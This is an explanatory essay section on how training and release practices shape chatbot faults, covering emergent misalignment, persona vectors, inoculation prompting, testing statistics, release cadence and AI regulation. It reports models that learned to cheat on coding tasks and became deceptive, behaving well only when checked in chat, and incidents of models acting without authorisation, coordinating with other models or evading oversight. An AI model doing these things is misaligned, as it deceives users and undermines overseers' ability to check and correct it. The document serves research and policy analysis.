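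The training examples need not look harmful individually. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a copy that they had told to be "evil and misaligned". They left that instruction out of the training data, but the sequences often contained numbers such as 666. The resulting model gave harmful answers too, mostly when a question had the same format as the training examples. A developer who tests only ordinary chat could therefore miss the problem.

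Stopping training early would not reliably prevent the broad change, because in tests on a Qwen model the change began while the model was still learning the coding task. OpenAI researchers had more success with better data, according to a summary by Betley and colleagues. The change appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and a little further training on good examples largely reversed it, even when those examples came from another field. Training on insecure code also strengthened an internal feature that the researchers called a "toxic persona", which then became active on unrelated questions.

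Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to monitor and limit such changes. Given a trait and a short description of it, a program generates prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, then computes the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases, much as Lu and colleagues did for the axis. The researchers computed vectors for evil, sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate in two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the hallucination vector to a model's activations made it invent information. A vector also became active before the model began to reply, so monitoring it could reveal the trait in advance.

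The researchers then trained the models on data that produced these traits. Even a dataset of wrong answers to mathematics problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Subtracting the vectors after training reversed the changes but made the models less capable. Adding the unwanted vector during training worked better. The model could then fit the bad examples without changing its own parameters in that direction, and it behaved well once the researchers stopped adding the vector. It lost little or no general knowledge.

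The vectors can also help developers choose data before training starts. The researchers used them to search a million real conversations for examples likely to strengthen a trait, then tested the predictions by training models on those examples. The method caught some examples that another language model had missed. For instance, answers to vague requests promoted hallucination, perhaps because the model had filled in details the user never gave.

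A related method, inoculation prompting, uses prompts instead of vectors. The training prompt explicitly permits the bad behaviour, so the model is less likely to learn it as part of its character. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tried this on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become deceptive in other ways. After standard safety training, such a model appeared well behaved in chat but still misbehaved when programming. Anthropic cautions that it is hard to predict which prompts will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

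### From open models to released chatbots

Lu and colleagues needed access to activations, so they used models that were already well behind the best commercial ones and that did not reason before answering. Drift may look different in a larger model with a long system prompt. People checked that the simulated conversations seemed natural, but a language model playing someone in distress is still a poor substitute for a person who is actually in distress.

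A single axis also leaves out most of a character. Between 4 and 19 directions were needed to account for 70% of the differences between the roles, depending on the model. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a scale for measuring role-play, and warns against treating it as the one true direction of the assistant persona. Some parts of a persona may not correspond to any direction at all.

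Keeping a model near the assistant end does not make it truthful either. A calm, professional assistant can still invent the title of a dissertation, and the tests of capping did not measure hallucination. The axis is also defined relative to the developer's assistant. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered people from the first message, so an axis computed from it would probably have had flattery at the assistant end, and capping would then have helped preserve the flattery.

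There is no public evidence that any developer uses activation capping in a released chatbot. *The Assistant Axis* describes its use in production as an open challenge, and the public demonstration is for research. Changing the activations of every reply also carries more risk than measuring them, so developers may well adopt monitoring first. Anthropic already uses related measurements when it tests models. For its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it examined internal patterns linked to emotions while the model was misbehaving.

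Inoculation prompting seems to be the furthest into practical use. The blog commentary *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reports that Anthropic already uses it to train Claude. The method is easier to adopt than capping because it changes only the training, not how the finished chatbot runs.

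## How release speed affects what testing can catch

More testing before a release lets developers find and remove more faults, but it delays the new version's improvements and the feedback that only users can give. An earlier release exposes more people to undiscovered faults.

Suppose a new version improves a share b of conversations and spoils a smaller share p. One more day of testing costs users a day of improvements. It also has some chance, c, of revealing the fault, which would otherwise last for T days after release. If a spoiled conversation does k times as much harm as an improved one does good, the extra day is worthwhile when

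c × p × T × k > b

If b is 1 in 1,000, p is 1 in 10,000, c is 26% and T is five days, k has to be about 8 or more. The harm from a wrong film time is probably less than eight times the benefit of a better answer, but the harm from encouraging someone to stop taking their medication is surely at least that large. The number of users doesn't affect this result, because having more users increases both the harm from the fault and the benefit of the improvements.

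### The chance of seeing a fault

If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in n test conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single conversation is free of the fault, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n conversations are. A fault that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations has about a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 test conversations. If people then had 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, the fault would appear about 10,000 times a day.

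| Fault rate | Chance of appearing in 3,000 tests | Chance in 30,000 tests | Times a day in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 100 |

Doubling the number of tests from 3,000 to 6,000 raises the chance of seeing the 1-in-10,000 fault to only 45%. Even if 3,000 conversations show no fault, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

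The number of test conversations depends on more than the time available. OpenAI replayed about 1.3 million old conversations, enough to contain roughly 130 examples of a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000. Extra time matters more for work that is hard to automate, such as long conversations with experts or building a test for a fault nobody had considered.

The formula also assumes that the checks detect the fault whenever it appears. If they detect it with probability r, the chance of finding it becomes 1 − (1 − pr)^n. When r is zero, that chance is zero, however large n is. Suppose the GPT-4o update produced excessive flattery in one conversation out of ten. A test of 3,000 conversations would have contained about 300 examples, and a test of 30,000 about 3,000, but OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy with which to count them.

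To catch a habit such as mentioning goblins, a tester has to notice that its rate has changed, which one example can't show. If the rate of replies containing "goblin" rose by 175%, from 1 in 10,000 to 2.75 in 10,000, the expected number in 3,000 replies would rise from 0.3 to about 0.8, which is too small a difference to detect. In 100,000 replies, it would rise from 10 to 27.5, which would be noticeable, but only to someone counting the word.

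### What a staged rollout changes

If one in 100 people who encounter the 1-in-10,000 fault reports it, the fault will occur about 100 times on average before the first report, whether the developer has released the new version to a few users or to all of them. A staged rollout mainly reduces the damage done while the developer reads the report, confirms the fault and rolls back the release. The table assumes these steps take a day.

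| Share of conversations using the new version | Average wait for the first report | Further occurrences during the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | 100 |
| 10% | 2.4 hours | 1,000 |
| 100% | 14 minutes | 10,000 |

A full release exposes the fault sooner but does far more harm before the developer can react. If only 1% of users have the update, the developer has to wait at least a few days before widening access, or the first reports will arrive after more users already have it. OpenAI rolled out the flattering update over two days, and the rollback alone took about 24 hours.

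The benefit also depends on who gets the early version. If most early users are programmers, they will find faults in code but may never have the kind of personal conversation in which a persona drifts. Users also can't report falsehoods that they believe.

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report. OpenAI was still refining the model during those months, so testers did not have the finished version for the full six months.

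In May 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risk in a single week. It had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. A *Washington Post* story republished by the Sun Journal cites three people who said members of the safety team felt pressured to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

A representative of the testing team replied that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the schedule was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and had agreed with senior managers that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a good precaution, and even the dismayed employees had expected the model to pass. But the company had warned its safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results,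 and it promised to allow more time in future.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models, including o3. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were not very fair. That same week OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without publishing a safety report, which made the spokesperson's claim harder to check.

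In 2026 it is easier to find out how often companies release models than how long they test them. Shao (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Google released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, the last three weeks after the one before. In July, 9to5Google (2026) quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the aim of "releasing models almost at a monthly cadence". By 18 November Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

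A short gap between releases does not prove that testing was short, because a company can test several models at once. Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users first. But short gaps leave a company less time to use complaints about one model to improve the next. Neon came three weeks after Carbon. Even with months between releases, OpenAI had not finished tracing the source of the goblins when it began training GPT-5.5.

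When releases are frequent, users also lose less if one is delayed for more testing. Neon scored one point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and cost about 17% less per task, so another week of testing would have deprived Carbon's users of relatively little. Delaying Argon would have deprived users of more, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put it 23 points above Google's previous model outside the Flash series.

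### Tests for catastrophe and tests for truth

The reports about GPT-4o and o3 are mainly about tests for catastrophic misuse. OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. Testers ask, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI pledged not to release a model that scored above "Medium" for such risks until safeguards had lowered the score.

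These tests look for the worst a model can do, so the testers don't sample ordinary conversations. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It then had outside assessors review the methods and results over several weeks. If this work were cut to days, testers could easily miss something important.

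A model can pass all of these tests and still invent court cases or flatter its users. Hallucination tests measure how often a model is wrong, and a computer can quickly ask and grade thousands of short questions. Persona tests need longer conversations and some standard for the character the developer wants.

The release of o3 shows that lack of time was not always the obstacle. OpenAI knew before the release that o3 made far more false claims about people than o1, because it published the figures in the system card. Six more months of the same testing would have made those figures more precise, but it would not have stopped the release unless OpenAI had decided beforehand what rate was too high.

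Developers still give more formal attention to dangerous behaviour than to hallucinations such as an invented refund policy. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misalignment. The examples in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* involve models acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models or evading oversight.

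### Releasing early or testing for longer

Supporters of iterative deployment want developers to release a series of versions and learn from how people use each one. Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft defended the Bing preview this way, telling NPR, "You have to actually go out and start to test it with customers."

The best evidence for this view comes from faults that depended on the outside world. Bing's chatbot found web pages about itself that did not exist before its launch, and hardly anyone had previously asked Google how many rocks to eat. Users also recognised the flattery in GPT-4o almost at once, after OpenAI's tests had missed it. Releases improve later laboratory tests too. OpenAI could replay 1.3 million real conversations only because people had already had them with earlier models. When each version changes only a little, a developer also has fewer possible causes to examine if something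 goes wrong.

This argument supports learning from users, but a developer can also do that with a small release, since one percent of 100 million daily conversations is still a million. The argument also assumes that the developer listens to users, and Microsoft did not act on a complaint from India for months before the Bing launch.

People who want longer testing point out that models are becoming more capable while the tests get shorter. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one tester said of OpenAI's schedule, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI days after the GPT-4o launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, another former employee, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date.

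They were chiefly concerned with severe risks, but there is good evidence for taking more care with everyday faults too. Bing's hostility and GPT-4o's flattery were not extremely rare, so employees could have found either fault before release. Some harm is also permanent, because a rollback cannot undo what a person did after relying on a bad answer.

Extra time before release helps only if the developer uses it well. OpenAI overruled expert testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt wrong, so another month of the same tests would probably have produced more good scores without changing the decision.

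### Galactica and the fear of falling behind

On 15 November 2022 Meta released an online demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopedias. Meta presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Users soon got it to write a confident article about the history of bears in space, and scientists found that it invented papers and attributed them to real researchers. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days, though researchers could still get the model itself.

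Meta had warned on Galactica's website that language models can hallucinate, so it knew about the fault before users encountered it. But it misjudged how much the fault would matter in a tool for scientists, who need references to be real. Withdrawing the tool quickly limited the damage.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later. It also invented references, but OpenAI kept it online and it became very popular. ChatGPT was a general chatbot rather than a scientific authority, so people may have judged it less strictly. Still, a competitor could easily have concluded that releasing a faulty chatbot was better for business than withdrawing one. By 2025, OpenAI was speeding up its releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to sources who spoke to the *Financial Times*.

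An example with invented numbers shows why a company may hurry even when it would prefer to wait. Two developers each decide whether to test for another month. Waiting costs a developer 1 point in delayed income and saves it 2 points by avoiding faults. If only one of them waits, it also loses 5 points' worth of customers to the other. The table gives the result for one developer:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
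|---|---|---|
| Wait | +1 | −4 |
| Release now | +5 | 0 |

Releasing now is better for each developer whatever its rival does, so both release and get a payoff of 0, although each would have got 1 if both had waited. A company loses a lot by waiting alone but little if its rivals also wait.

The argument depends heavily on how many customers a late company loses. Google's recent experience suggests the loss need not be permanent. Shao reported in early September 2026 that Google had repeatedly delayed its flagship model. At the end of that month, Argon equalled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis again counted Google among the top three laboratories. However, the index measures what models can do, not how many customers left in the meantime, and a smaller company without Google's other income might not survive such a delay.

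Some industry leaders now favour slowing down together. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. He was worried about the dangers of faster AI progress, not about sycophancy or false citations, but a slower schedule would leave more time to look for those too.

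A voluntary slowdown is fragile because, as the table shows, each company has a reason to break it. Competitors who agree to delay their products may also breach competition law. Even if no company lost market position, users would still have to wait for improvements. A rule that applied to every developer would deal with the first two problems, provided it required tests for hallucination and unstable persona.

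### What the rules cover

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directed government agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who would also get it early. The government uses a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which ones are covered. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

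In practice, the government has gone further. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing system with no legal basis. The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, but these events do support its view that the arrangement is less voluntary than described.

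The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that even the range of models the framework covers was unclear. The framework could therefore contain tests that outsiders don't know about, but the order provides only for an assessment of cyber capabilities. A chatbot could pass that assessment and still invent citations or declare its love to users.

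The European Union's AI Act formally requires more. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones, must also evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The office can demand access to a model, require changes and, in serious cases, ask for a recall. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

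A code of practice offers providers one way to show that they comply. The European Commission says the code is voluntary and its safety chapter concerns only a few companies. According to the law firm BCLP, those that sign must give the AI Office a safety report before they release a model covered by that chapter. This gives them a reason to finish some testing before the launch.

The required tests mostly cover other dangers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, and consider model features that could cause them, such as a tendency to hallucinate. A provider might therefore have to examine hallucination if it could endanger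 people on a large scale, but the code does not set a limit on ordinary false answers.

Persona faults are in much the same position. A provider could reasonably treat flattery that reinforces delusions in many users as a risk to public health, but a chatbot that is merely rude or fawning would hardly count. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also applies only to models, not to AI systems, which are the finished products built on them. Many persona faults arise in the product, for instance when a company changes a system prompt, and a report on the underlying model may not cover such changes. Preventing these faults still depends on the company's own review of prompt edits.

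Since 2 August 2026, a newer EU rule has required providers of finished chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. The rule would have barred Cursor's support bot from signing itself "Sam" to a European customer without some notice that it was a bot, but it would not have stopped the bot from inventing the policy. The law mostly deals with ordinary falsehoods after they have done damage, through cases such as the one the publishers brought against Google in Munich.
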